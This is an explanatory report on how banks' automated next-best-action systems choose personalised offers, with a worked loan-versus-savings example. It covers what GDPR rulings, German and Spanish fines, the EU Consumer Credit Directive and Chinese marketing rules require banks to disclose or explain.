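# Explaining and Auditing Automated Personalisation in Banking: What Regulators Require

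## How does a bank choose an offer for one customer, and what is there to explain?

Personalisation in banking means using data about a customer to choose an offer, price, message or recommendation for them. One customer may therefore see a loan in the banking app while another sees a savings account. Computer models do most of the choosing. The models and rules that decide which offer a customer sees make up an offer-selection system, which banks and software vendors usually call "next best action".

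Banks used to choose offers by campaign. Marketing staff picked a product, listed the customers who fitted a profile and wrote to all of them. An offer-selection system starts instead with one customer, compares the products the bank could offer her and picks one, possibly every time she logs in. It makes a very large number of small choices, and no member of staff looks at most of them. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all have rules that bear on how a bank must account for such choices. Most of those rules grew out of lending, where the choice is whether a person gets credit at all, and it is often unclear how far they apply to an advertisement.

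### How common such systems are

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common rules for EU banks, put the share of EU banks using artificial intelligence at 92% in September 2025, with the other 8% testing or discussing it. One use listed in the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) is profiling or clustering of clients, which means grouping customers by their behaviour, preferences or transaction history. Banks use these groups to select offers, but the EBA does not report what share of banks do this profiling.

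A newer survey, EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), is no more informative about how banks choose offers. The 85 banks that responded were asked about nineteen uses of AI, including the maintenance of IT systems and cash machines but not marketing or the choice of offers. The closest category is "Other profiling / clustering (e.g. segmentation)". The word "AI" may be part of the problem. As Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, financial regulators have no globally accepted definition of it, and broad definitions can include basic statistical models that the industry has used for years. The model behind a loan offer can be that basic, so two banks with the same system might answer such a survey differently.

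In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers, surveyed 196 financial firms and found that 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported 75% in the previous survey and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warned that the samples differ. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions in 2026, 16% used AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) for automated messages to customers, and 34% did so or planned to.

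Banks seem to be slower to use AI for selling than for internal work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the five most common uses were in the back office, with 79% of firms at least piloting process automation. In the EBA's 2025 figures, 55% of surveyed banks already had general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, most commonly fraud alerts, help for call-centre staff and self-service information. So most banks probably have the means to let a model choose offers, but the surveys do not show how many do.

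### From customer data to an offer

The bank starts with the data it already holds on a customer: her balances, card payments, salary credits, products, age and address, her taps and searches in the app, and earlier messages and what she did with them. Some banks also buy data, for instance from a credit bureau.

Models can rarely use such records directly, so software first turns them into features, the input variables of a model. Examples are the average balance over the past 90 days and the number of visits to the loan page this month. People at the bank chose the 90-day period and decided which payments count as rent. Some features are predictions, such as an estimate of income for a customer whose salary goes to another bank. At this point the bank is already profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, even though it has not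 offered the customer anything.

The models come next, often one for each product. The simplest kind produces a propensity score, the estimated probability that a customer takes a product if the bank offers it. Data scientists fit it to records of past offers and responses. Its weakness is that it finds the people most likely to buy, and many of them would have bought anyway. An uplift model deals with this by estimating two probabilities, *p*₁ with the offer and *p*₀ without it, and taking the difference:

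uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

To estimate *p*₀ well, a bank needs a control group of randomly chosen customers who do not receive the offer. Even with more data, the bank cannot observe any one customer's uplift, because she either saw the offer or did not. The system instead assigns her the average uplift of customers with similar features.

The bank then applies rules that staff write by hand. Eligibility rules remove products that the customer cannot have, because she is under 18 or fails a preliminary credit check. Exclusion rules remove products that the bank does not want to show her, because she already has one, is behind on her payments, has opted out of marketing, or has had three messages this week. A bank can run some of these rules before the models to save computing. Products removed at that stage never get a score, so the bank has no score to explain if she later asks why she never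 saw one of them.

Whatever remains goes into a ranking. One sensible formula multiplies the uplift by the margin, the amount that the bank earns on each sale:

value of an offer = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × margin

The system offers the customer the product with the highest value. Staff may also apply a multiplier to raise the value of whichever product the bank wants to promote that quarter. Some systems make random offers to a small share of customers to learn how people respond to offers they would not normally see. The correct explanation for those customers is that their offer was chosen at random.

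The system, or another one behind it, then picks the wording and the channel, which may be a banner in the app, an email, a letter or a prompt on a call-centre adviser's screen. Finally, it records whether the customer ignored the message, opened it, applied or complained. Her response joins the decision log, which stores the data the system had about her at that moment, what it computed and what it did. The bank uses the response when it next refits the models. If the bank never offers a customer a savings account, it gets no evidence of how she would respond to one. Past choices therefore affect later estimates, though this is hard to see from any single offer.

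### A loan or a savings account

Suppose the rules leave two products for one customer, a personal loan and a savings account. She would take the loan with probability 8% if the bank offered it and 7% if it did not, and the bank earns 400 euros on each loan. The probabilities for the savings account are 12% and 9%, and the bank earns 50 euros on each account.

| | Loan | Savings account |
|---|---|---|
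| Probability with the offer (propensity) | 8% | 12% |
| Probability without the offer | 7% | 9% |
| Uplift | 1 percentage point | 3 percentage points |
| Margin per sale | €400 | €50 |
| Uplift × margin | €4.00 | €1.50 |

The system shows the loan. If the bank shows the loan to 100 such customers, 8 borrow, but 7 would have borrowed anyway, so the offers bring in 400 euros from one extra loan, or 4 euros per offer. If it shows them the savings account instead, it gets 150 euros from 3 extra accounts, or 1.50 euros per offer.

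A system that ranked offers by propensity alone would have shown the savings account (12%, against 8% for the loan), and so would one that ranked by uplift alone (3 percentage points against 1). The loan ranks first only when the formula includes the margin. Multiplying propensity by margin also puts it first, at 32 euros against 6. If the bank earned less than 150 euros on a loan, the same customer with the same data would see the savings account.

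The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the true probability without the offer were 7.7% for the loan, not 7%, the uplift would shrink to 0.3 points, the loan offer would be worth 1.20 euros and the savings account would be the better offer. Even to tell an 8% response from a 7% response by the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), a bank needs about 11,000 customers with the offer and another 11,000 without it. Those numbers are for the average over one group, whereas an uplift model tries to estimate such differences for many kinds of customer at once.

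### Several true answers

The bank could give several true explanations for why she saw the loan. If she had visited the loan page twice that month and the visits raised her score, it could say "because you looked at our loans". It could also say that a model estimated the offer would raise her chance of borrowing by one percentage point, that a rule had removed the bank's credit card from the list because she already has it, or that the bank earns eight times as much on a loan as on a savings account.

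Some of these answers are more informative than others. One way to compare them is to change one thing and see whether the offer changes. If the two margins were equal, the bank would offer her the savings account instead, even though her page visits were the same. An explanation that mentioned only the visits would be true, but it would leave her thinking that the bank had picked the product she was most likely to want.

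The short answer seems reasonable for a poster in a branch window, where a defender can argue that every shop promotes what is profitable, that customers know this, and that margins are trade secrets. It is less convincing for a message headed "recommended for you", because the customer will think the message is about her. The formula does not measure whether the loan would make her better off, and the one extra borrower in a hundred is by definition someone who would not have borrowed without the prompt.

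Which of these answers the bank owes her, if any, depends on the rule, and a given rule may require only one. A duty to disclose which personal data the bank used concerns the page visits. A duty to give reasons for refusing credit concerns the eligibility check, but the bank refused her nothing. A duty to sell fairly might cover the margin. A bank could meet one of these duties in full and still be unprepared to meet the others.

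### Explaining a model and explaining an offer

Regulators discuss this under the term explainability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses the term for the extent to which somebody can explain a model's output to a human. It distinguishes this from interpretability, the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. A scorecard that adds ten points for a steady salary and subtracts five for a recent overdraft is interpretable, because anyone can see how the total was reached. A large neural network is not, but an analyst can change its inputs, watch the output and form some account of why this customer scored 8%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading.

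Official definitions of explainability differ on who the explanation is for. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also defined it by what bank personnel can reasonably understand. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says the people affected should get easy-to-understand information about how the outcome came about. A technical memo on the loan model could satisfy the US definitions and still be useless to the customer.

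An explanation can also cover either a whole model or a single output, such as one customer's 8%. An explanation of a whole model describes how it behaves across all customers, for instance that visits to the loan page raise the loan score more than any other input does. The two explanations can differ, because the input that matters most overall may have played no part for a customer who never opened the loan page. For single outputs, analysts often use feature attribution, which divides the output among the inputs, or a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

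In offer selection, though, neither kind of explanation is enough if it covers only the model. Even a perfect explanation of the loan model would account only for the 8% and the 7%, while the choice to show the loan also depended on the savings model, the rules and the two margins. A bank that buys a tool to explain its models can easily overlook this.

An audit trail is the set of records that lets someone who was not there reconstruct what happened. It includes the customer's decision log, the versions of the models, the changes to the rules and margins, and who approved them. A bank might have an audit trail without an explanation, such as a flawless log of a neural network that nobody can explain. It could also send customers reasons for an offer but have no record that those reasons were true on the day.

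### Who needs the explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors says the depth of an explanation should fit its audience, with more technical information for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. This guidance is for insurers, but the same reasoning applies to banks, which have four main audiences for explanations.

The customer needs a short explanation in plain words that is specific to her. Ideally she can act on it, by correcting a wrong income estimate or telling the bank to stop personalising her offers. She may also ask for it months later, when the models have changed.

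Business staff include the marketing manager who sets the multipliers and the adviser who speaks to the customer by phone. The manager needs to know what the system tends to do and when it goes wrong. Under American supervisory guidance from 2011, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, the business areas that use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs do not seem to make sense. For example, if every customer under 25 started seeing loan offers, someone in marketing should notice and be able to ask why. The adviser needs to know much less than the manager, roughly what the customer needs and a little more.

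Validators test a model independently of the people who built it, and internal auditors check that the bank followed its own procedures. Both need more than a summary. Validators need the model's theory, assumptions, data and known limitations, and enough access to repeat the work. In the example, they would want to know where the 7% came from, how large the control group was, and whether anyone had checked if a small error in the 7% would change the ranking. Auditors would look for evidence that someone approved the 400 euros, since that number decided the outcome.

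Finally, a supervisor wants assurance that the bank understands the risks it is taking, and may ask about the whole system or about one complaint. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model's results if nobody can understand them. They also give the main argument against very strict explainability requirements, which is that these could block models that perform better and serve customers better. This trade-off is serious for a model that sets a bank's capital, but it is less clear how much anyone would lose if the bank chose its loan banners with a simpler model, at least where that model performs about as well.

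Which supervisor asks a bank to explain an offer depends on the risk. Prudential authorities oversee the soundness of banks and issue the guidance on models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that this guidance usually concentrates on models for regulatory capital, so offer models are a marginal concern. Conduct authorities oversee how firms treat customers, including in sales and marketing. Consumer credit rules govern lending, including the reasons a bank must give when it turns somebody down, and in some countries a separate body enforces them. Britain splits prudential and conduct supervision between the Bank of England and the FCA, while the Monetary Authority of Singapore does both. Crisanto and colleagues found that few of these bodies have written rules specifically for AI, partly because they think existing rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already cover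 it. Data protection authorities are not financial regulators, but they get involved earliest because their rules apply whenever a bank uses personal data, even if the customer never sees an offer.

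## May a bank profile its customers for marketing, and what must it tell them?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data in the European Union since 2018. A bank can break it by analysing customer data even if it never uses the results, and one German bank was fined 900,000 euros for such an analysis. Britain kept its own version of the regulation when it left the Union.

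### Consent or legitimate interest

Any use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds. A bank can easily justify using data to run a current account or check for money laundering, because a contract or another law requires it. Marketing is harder to justify, since the bank can run the account without predicting whether its holder wants a loan. In practice, the bank has to choose between consent and legitimate interest.

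Consent means that the customer agrees by a clear act, for a specific purpose, knowing what she is agreeing to and free to refuse. She can withdraw it at any time. Legitimate interest lets the bank use her data without asking if the bank's interest is lawful, the data is needed to pursue it, and her own interests do not outweigh it. The bank weighs these interests itself, and a regulator may redo the weighing years later. The result depends largely on what the customer could reasonably expect, given her relationship with the bank.

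The choice of legal basis affects how many customers a bank can profile for marketing. A bank relying on legitimate interest can profile everyone who doesn't object, while one relying on consent can profile only those who say yes, which excludes anyone who ignores the question. Under the preamble to the GDPR, direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest, which gives banks a reason to try that basis first.

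Whichever legal ground it picks, the bank must tell customers what that ground is, what it will do with their data, who will receive the data and the source of any data it buys. If it relies on legitimate interest, it must also name the interest. These disclosures describe the processing in general, so a notice that the bank analyses payments to select offers could satisfy most of the requirements without telling a customer why she saw a loan instead of a savings account. Customers have a stronger right to an explanation for some automated decisions. They can also ask for a free copy of their data.

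Finally, a customer can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the bank cannot refuse. For most other uses based on legitimate interest, she has to point to her own situation, and the company may contest the objection. The right to object to direct marketing also covers the profiling behind it, so an offer-selection system has to remove customers who have opted out before it computes their scores. If it removes them afterwards, it is still profiling people who told the bank to stop.

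Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined CaixaBank 50,000 euros in July 2021 for sending advertising to someone who had already objected, according to the entry *Caixabank S.A.* in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

### App stores and statement printers

In 2022, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony announced a €900,000 fine on a bank for building advertising profiles (LfD Niedersachsen, *900.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen Kreditinstitut wegen Profilbildung zu Werbezwecken*). The authority did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker's *Hannoversche Volksbank* does so in its title.

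The bank wanted to know which customers liked digital media, so that it could contact them more through electronic channels, partly for advertising. With a contractor's help, it analysed how much current and former customers spent in app stores, how often they used the statement printers, and how much money they transferred online compared with their use of the branches. It then checked the results against a credit bureau's data and added more data from the bureau.

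This seems fairly mild for marketing. The bank was working out whom to email, and it had sent most customers information about the analysis beforehand. When the authority set the fine, it took into account that the bank had cooperated and had made no further use of the results. The fine was not yet final when the authority announced it.

LfD Niedersachsen accepted that a bank has an interest in advertising to its customers, but gave that interest little weight because lawmakers let people object to advertising without giving reasons. The authority weighed the bank's interest against customers' expectations. Barbara Thiel, who headed the authority at the time, said people do not generally expect a company to search large stores of data for their leanings towards a product or a way of communicating. They expect it even less when a credit bureau is involved, since data from separate parts of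 their lives then end up in one profile. In her view, companies need consent for this. The leaflets were not enough, because they told customers about the analysis without getting their agreement to it.

### The 162 data fields

Six weeks later the authority turned to scores much closer to those in an offer-selection system. It had been examining a cooperative bank that was piloting "smart data" methods, and before finishing the examination, it warned the other 89 cooperative banks in the state. The methods produced what were in effect propensity scores. They estimated each customer's likely interest in a product such as a mortgage, a credit card or a securities savings plan, and customers with suitable scores then got advertising for it (LfD Niedersachsen, 2022).

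The score for a consumer loan used 162 data fields. From the customer's payments it took, among other things:

- whether she received social benefits
- her salary or pension
- her spending on food and household goods
- the cost of her car
- basic bills such as energy
- her cash withdrawals
- her spending through services such as PayPal and Amazon

The bank also bought data about her neighbourhood from outside firms, so her score for a loan could change with her neighbours' circumstances. The data included household incomes, the average number of children, the share of residents with an intermediate school certificate, the share who were divorced, and local spending power for loans and insurance.

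Income and car costs plausibly do help to predict borrowing, but the authority objected because customers do not expect their bank to forecast their behaviour from their payments. Legitimate interest was therefore again not a valid legal basis.

This time the bank also had consent forms, but LfD Niedersachsen rejected those too. A customer could agree to profiling for advertising in general, but could not decide whether the bank used a particular scoring method or how far the profiling went. The form allowed only one answer, even if she did not mind a score for savings plans but strongly objected to a loan score that used her benefit payments.

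### Asking properly

The authority later heard that the warning had led banks across Germany to suspend the methods while they revised them. In 2023 new consent requests appeared in online banking, and LfD Niedersachsen soon received complaints about them. Customers could agree or click a button labelled "do not agree now". They could not refuse permanently, so the request kept reappearing, every six weeks in the cases the authority examined.

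Consent has to be freely given. LfD Niedersachsen reasoned that people may feel pushed into agreeing if refusing takes extra effort for no good reason. It told three banks that it would prohibit them from using consents collected this way. *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024*, the authority's activity report, records that the banks added a refuse button in time to avoid the ban, and no fines followed over the button.

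The authority later fined banks over the scoring. It closed one case with a fine in 2023, then fined credit institutions in 12 proceedings in 2024, for 631,000 euros in total, or about 53,000 each on average. These institutions had combined payment data with age, marital status, length of the customer relationship and neighbourhood figures such as new car registrations. In 2025 the authority imposed a fine of 485,000 euros after attempts to reach a settlement failed. That fine was not final at the time of LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, which puts all the authority's GDPR fines for the year at about 705,000 euros. Four banks had sued in 2023 over orders to hand over information about their scoring, although they had handed over documents.

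Late in 2025 a working group of cooperative banks showed the authority a draft of another consent form, and this time the authority approved of it. The form sets out the purposes and the processing briefly and in simple terms, and customers can open a further page with more detail. Neither answer is highlighted with a green button or larger type, and the option to refuse is visible without scrolling. The banks planned to present the form to customers early in 2026. According to LfD Niedersachsen, customers decide whether the bank may carry out the analyses. The authority does not mention a separate choice for each score, the lack of which it criticised in 2022. Either the form offers one or the authority now thinks a single clear question is enough, and a bank that wants to copy the form needs to know which.

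The record also leaves unclear how much profiling a bank can do without consent. The authority objected to analysing large stores of data and to using payment data or purchased data. A bank that writes to every customer with a current account but no savings account does none of these things, so it probably doesn't need their consent. Choosing customers by their visits to the loan page is a less clear case.

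### CaixaBank and its former customer

The Spanish cases were more about what customers knew. *Spanish Data Protection Authority (AEPD) imposes fine of 6.000.000 EUR on CAIXABANK* (2021), published by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, summarises the larger one. The AEPD fined the bank four million euros for using clients' data unlawfully and two million for informing them badly. The bank's document did not explain well enough which categories of data it used, for what purposes and on what legal ground, and it was weakest where the bank relied on legitimate interest. The explanation probably matters most there, since a customer who never learns of the profiling cannot object to it.

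The other case began with a man who had not been a CaixaBank customer since 2014. According to Conformally (2021), a compliance website, he found that the bank had requested information about him from another company and included him in a campaign offering pre-approved credit. The lender was CaixaBank Payments & Consumer, part of the same group. It had assessed people's creditworthiness, built financial profiles from the results and advertised cards and loans on that basis. The AEPD fined it three million euros and ordered it to comply because the consent it had collected was neither specific nor informed, according to the EDPB's *AEPD fine of EUR 3,000,000 to CAIXABANK PAYMENTS & CONSUMER EFC* (2022). Lenders normally check credit when somebody applies for a loan, but this one did so to decide whom to advertise to, including a man who had not applied.

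Both companies asked the AEPD to reconsider, an optional step in Spain before going to court. The courts have since ruled on a similar fine, of five million euros, against another bank, BBVA. The National High Court annulled it in February 2023 and the Supreme Court restored it in 2024, as the law firm ECIJA explains in *¿En qué forma y grado queda vinculada la AEPD* (2024). The dispute was about procedure, and the Supreme Court held that the AEPD could start from individual complaints and go on to examine the bank's whole privacy policy. According to El Cronista, the court requires an objective link between the complaints and the policy, and the bank must have a real chance to respond. A customer's complaint about a loan offer can therefore lead the AEPD to review the privacy notice sent to all customers.

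CaixaBank's *POLITICA DE PRIVACIDAD* groups the bank's uses of data by legal ground, with separate headings for consent and legitimate interest. The AEPD had found this kind of information lacking.

### Is profiling a service to the customer?

Banks can make a reasonable case for profiling customers for marketing without asking their consent. Good scores let a bank send each customer a few messages they are likely to want, instead of sending everything to everyone. Payment data might show that a customer pays interest on a permanent overdraft when an instalment loan would cost her less. The bank already holds this data, and it can compare itself to a shopkeeper who remembers what his regulars buy without asking for their written consent.

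The comparison with the shopkeeper is weak, though, because he sees only what people buy from him, and a bank sees payments to every shop. Thiel made a similar argument that payment data contain information about people's consumption, relationships, finances and tastes, and allow many inferences about their working and private lives, so customers need to control how the bank uses them. The overdraft example is also weak, because a bank could use its data to find customers who would save money with a loan, but a system that ranks offers by uplift and margin does not select customers on that basis.

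The banks have a better point about the right to object. The Lower Saxony authority treats the ease of objecting as a sign that lawmakers gave advertising little weight. But profiling arguably intrudes less on a customer who can stop it whenever she likes, which should tip the balance towards the bank. This argument would be convincing if customers knew about the profiling, but few are likely to when the notice arrives among other papers or leaves out the categories of data.

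If profiling is a service to customers, it is fair to expect banks to ask for consent, so that those who want it can agree. But most people dismiss pop-up questions without reading them, so neither a low consent rate nor a low objection rate shows whether customers like personalised offers. Since most will do nothing either way, the dispute is over whether a bank may treat silence as agreement. Lower Saxony's position is that it may not, at least for payment data.

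### Telling the customer that an offer is personalised

Even if a customer has agreed to profiling, a further duty applies to credit offers. Article 13 of the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), requires member states to make lenders and credit intermediaries tell consumers, clearly and comprehensibly, whenever a personalised offer they see is based on "automated processing of personal data".

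The article requires little more than that. A line under the banner such as "We selected this offer for you by automated analysis of your data" would probably be enough. The bank does not have to say which data it used, how the system chose, what it earns on the loan or what other customers see. The article also gives the customer no way to refuse, so she has to rely on the GDPR, which the directive leaves untouched. Article 18 of the directive requires more, but it concerns the assessment of whether a borrower can repay.

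Even the scope of this small duty is unclear. Under recital 46 of the preamble, when lenders personalise the price of an offer, consumers should know that the price is personalised and that the data used may include inferences about them, so that they can consider the risks before they buy. Article 13 uses the broader word "offer", which on a plain reading covers a loan at the standard rate that the system picked for one customer. A bank might reply that a banner is only an advertisement until it carries terms the customer could accept. The article has applied only since 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to choose between the two readings.

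It also covers only some of what a bank sells, because the directive applies to consumer credit of up to 100,000 euros and mostly leaves out mortgages. In the earlier example of the loan and the savings account, the bank would have to label the loan as personalised but could show the savings account without a label, even though the same system chose both. A customer who notices the label on the loan might well conclude that the savings account offer is the same for everybody.

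The directive also bans sending out credit cards or raising overdrafts and card limits unless the consumer has asked (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2024, *A Third Directive on Consumer Credit*). Advertising credit to existing customers remains lawful, so an offer-selection system may suggest a higher card limit but may not apply one unless the consumer asks. Every advertisement for credit must warn that borrowing costs money, and member states may prohibit advertisements they consider risky, such as those that stress how quickly the money arrives.

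The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025 and apply a year later. If a state is late, a customer generally cannot rely on Article 13 against a private bank, so a bank operating in several countries has to check each national statute. The wording should not vary much between them, because the directive is meant to harmonise the rules fully. A state would therefore have trouble adding to Article 13 a requirement that lenders give reasons for personalised offers.

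### China's off switch

China gives customers a practical control that Article 13 does not. Under its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company that markets to people through automated decision-making must offer them an option not based on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. Under rules in force since March 2022, online services that use recommendation algorithms must tell users so, let them turn the recommendations off, and let them select or delete the tags that describe them.

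Eight Chinese agencies, including the central bank, issued measures on financial marketing in April 2026 that took effect on 30 September, more than four years after the first draft, as reported in Caixin's *China Imposes Sweeping Curbs on Online Financial Marketing* (2026). 李, 权 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *大一统的尝试* that the measures put all kinds of financial products under one set of marketing rules for the first time. They expect the greatest effect on platforms that find borrowers for banks. Payment companies must also keep loans visibly apart from payment methods on the checkout page, so that customers don't borrow by accident.

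Wang Pengbo, an analyst at the consultancy Botong, told the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) (China Securities Journal) that platforms will have to change their recommendation algorithms, offer recommendations that are not personalised and let users switch the algorithm off. They must also use only marketing content that the financial institution has approved. He expects the cost to drive some small platforms out of the market.

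The Chinese switch lets a customer keep seeing offers without the personalisation, but it does not obviously stop the company from scoring her in the background. The European objection does stop the scoring, and it can end the marketing as well. A European bank that wants to keep advertising to customers who refuse only the profiling needs a standard offer to show them, as a Chinese platform does, and that offer could be the bank's most profitable loan.

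## When does a personalised offer count as a decision that must be explained?

A European customer can learn from her bank's notices that it profiles her and that a loan offer was based on automated processing. But the GDPR gives her a right to know why she saw the loan instead of a savings account only if the decision was solely automated, meaning it was made without meaningful human involvement, and had a legal or similarly significant effect on her.

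Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company has taken such a decision, Article 15, which gives people the right to a copy of their data, also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Most personalised offers probably fall below this threshold, but some do not, and a bank that misjudges one may have taken a decision that the GDPR prohibits.

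### What Article 22 prohibits

In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the European Union's highest court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way (CJEU, 2023).

A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, she has the right to have a human review the decision, to give her own view and to contest it. The prohibition applies even if she never complains, so a bank has to work out in advance which of its decisions are covered. The cooperative banks in Lower Saxony now ask customers to consent to marketing analysis, but this would probably not be enough,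 because it is not explicit consent to automated decisions.

### A score that decides

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

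The CJEU disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If calculating the score did not count as a decision, the Court reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would generally not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

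Austria's data protection authority has since applied the ruling to the credit bureau KSV1870, according to the trade site PPC Land. The bureau could not show that it had explicit consent for its scoring, or that the scoring was necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

After SCHUFA, a bank will find it hard to argue that its model only prepares a decision that an adviser then makes. If advisers nearly always read out the offer on their screen, the system has chosen it. Human involvement counts when advisers have the authority and information to choose a different offer, and a bank that wants to rely on their involvement should know how often they do so.

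The Court did not specify what counts as drawing strongly on a score. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly does so, but it is less clear whether one that refuses 60% of them does. The ruling also concerned a separate company, SCHUFA, that scored people for its own business. A software vendor that runs a bank's models on the bank's instructions is in a different position, and in that case the bank is responsible for the whole process.

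Banks usually select offers without human involvement, so whether Article 22 applies depends almost entirely on how much the offer affects the customer.

### Four offers

European data protection authorities generally accept that a targeted advertisement does not affect people significantly, and this seems right for most banners. In the earlier example, the customer can ignore the loan banner and still open a savings account. But the authorities also consider how intrusive the profiling was, what people expected, how the advertisement reached them and whether the advertiser used knowledge of their weaknesses. Somebody in financial trouble who keeps seeing advertisements for expensive loans may take one and end up deeper in debt.

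A bank would struggle to claim that it did not know a customer was in financial trouble, since it can see the overdraft and the returned direct debits. An uplift model can make things worse because it targets people who borrow only when prompted, some of whom may be short of money. The rule that removes loans for customers behind on their payments helps, but it misses those who stay up to date by borrowing elsewhere. So a banner that is harmless for one customer could be a significant decision about another.

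A pre-approved credit limit is harder to classify. The bank checks the credit of customers who have not applied and tells some of them that they can borrow up to, say, 5,000 euros. If a customer accepts and receives the money without another check, the pre-approval was the credit decision. Article 22 very probably applies to it and to the 5,000-euro limit. If the customer still has to apply and undergo a full assessment, the message is closer to an advertisement.

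Where Article 22 applies, the bank needs one of the exceptions, and it is hard to argue that the check is necessary for a contract the customer has not asked for. Unless a national law authorises the check, the bank therefore needs explicit consent. Automatically cutting an existing limit is more serious than offering a new one, because the customer may be relying on it.

With a personalised interest rate, the size of the difference matters. On a loan of 10,000 euros over five years, a customer pays about 1,600 euros in interest at 6% and about 2,455 euros at 9%, a difference of 855 euros. Once she signs, the rate is a term of her contract. The bank can reply that she agreed to it and could have borrowed elsewhere. Data protection authorities have in mind prices so high that they effectively shut somebody out, and a rate of 9% doesn't do that to most people. A customer who pays 6.1% instead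 of 6% pays only about 28 euros more, which hardly counts as significant. Neither the GDPR nor the Court's rulings on credit scores set a threshold for how large the difference must be.

The hardest case is an offer the customer is never shown, because she does not know there is anything to ask about. She loses very little if the system ranked a savings account second but anyone can open one on the bank's website. The threshold would be unworkable if withholding such an offer counted as a decision that must be explained. A bank with 20 products and a million customers that shows each customer one offer withholds 19 million others every time it runs the system.

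Leaving a customer out of a personalised offer is more likely to count as a decision if the bank sells the product only by invitation, such as a cheaper loan for selected customers, or if a preliminary credit check removed her. She has in effect failed a credit assessment without applying. The GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, but she made no application. Whether her exclusion counts as a decision probably depends on whether she could get the product by asking for it. If she could, the exclusion does her little harm, and she can challenge the refusal if she applies and the bank turns her down automatically. If she cannot apply, she has a decent argument that leaving her out was itself a decision.

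### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a company must explain once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

When CK asked for an explanation, the bureau gave her information that included a score showing very good credit standing, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain the result. CK then asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, to do so. The city refused on the grounds that the bureau had told her enough, although it had given her no further information.

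She went to court again, and this time an expert drew up a list of what the bureau should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

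The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of her data the company used and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The company must meet this standard even if its model is complicated. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, might be enough.

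The words "actually applied" are the hardest part to satisfy. The bureau's account did not fit the outcome, and the Court required it to explain the difference. A bank that sends every rejected customer the same description of its model therefore runs a risk, because the description may be accurate in general but wrong about a particular customer's case. To explain individual decisions accurately, the bank needs a decision log that records what the system did at the time.

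The bureau had also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal such secrets, but the Court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see.

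Lenders have a fair argument for some secrecy. A competitor could copy a detailed scoring formula, and applicants who knew the exact weights could rearrange their accounts for a month before applying. The Court's procedure protects against both, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the Court's ruling. Most people who are refused a phone contract will not wait that long, so the content of the company's first reply matters a great deal in practice.

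### What the bank has to tell the customer

The two rulings do not cover every personalised offer, but they make the difference between the two sides of the threshold fairly clear.

| | Solely automated decision with significant effect | Any other personalised offer |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | That the bank takes such decisions, the logic behind them and their likely consequences | That the bank profiles customers, why, and on what legal ground |
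| On request | Her data, including scores, and how the system used them to reach this result | Her data, including scores |
| Her remedies | Usually human review, a chance to give her view and to contest the decision | Objection to direct marketing |
| What the bank may leave out | The full algorithm and a list of every step | Reasons for the choice |

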